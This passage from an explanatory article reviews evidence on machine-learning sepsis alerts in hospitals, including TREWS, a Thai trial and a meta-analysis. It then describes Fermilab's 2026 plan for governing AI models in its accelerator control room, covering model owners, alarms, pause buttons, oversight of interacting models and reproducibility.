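In 2022, a companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues reported that among patients with sepsis, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This would be a large benefit if the alert caused it. But staff were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with other severe illnesses, who may have been more likely to die anyway, and the adjustment could only account for what the hospital recorded. The developers also have a stake in the result. Bayesian Health sells TREWS, and its founder, Suchi Saria, led the research, according to *Early warnings, few false alerts* in Becker's Hospital Review.

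Evidence from other hospitals is consistent with this. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different model, and found that in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients and also found lower mortality with alerts, though some of the alerts were simpler electronic ones or warnings passed on by staff.

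Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured what happened in real care. One, a trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. An alert can evidently speed up treatment, and a gain of about 8 points is believable. All of these studies tested an alert together with the response to it, so a hospital that buys only the software may not get the same results. Wong and colleagues likewise advise hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model to plan how staff will handle false alarms.

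### Plans for an accelerator control room

Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, is working out similar arrangements before it puts AI into routine use. Its control system covers more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. Most of its automation is still simple, such as scripts that scan the beam or controllers that hold a magnet at a set current. It detects anomalies mainly by checking individual readings against fixed limits. When conditions drift outside a controller's range, an expert has to come to the control room, take measurements and work out new settings.

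*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk et al., 2026) lists what should be in place before a model goes live. The experts on each machine and the operations department have to agree on what the model is expected to do. The model needs a primary and a secondary owner, who maintain it and take calls when it fails. Operators need clear alarms, a display of the model's performance and, where appropriate, a button to pause it. The developer has to make sure operators understand how the model behaves and how to respond to each alarm.

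The plan also addresses interactions between models, a problem that a hospital with a single alert system doesn't have. Two models may affect the same beam, and each may react to the other's changes. An operator who looked at either model alone might find nothing wrong. Miceli and colleagues therefore want an oversight system to watch for such combinations and prevent them from running at the same time.

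The plan would also solve most of the problems with the bank's explanation request. It calls for storing each deployed model with its code, its software environment and a reference to its training data, so an engineer can rebuild the version that was running on a given day. It also calls for recording changes in an input's calibration in the data itself. Fermilab has at least five ways of timestamping measurements, and the plan recommends a single master clock because an engineer needs to know the order of events to work out what caused a fault.

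This plan is from March 2026, so it has no results yet, and nobody knows how readily operators will trust the models or press the pause button. Miceli and colleagues expect AI to help most at first with predictive maintenance and detecting faults in support equipment, and the pump model does much the same job. The pump plant could copy most of their rules with little effort. The hardest to copy would be having a second owner, since the plant may have only one engineer who understands the model, and a pump could fail while that engineer is on holiday.
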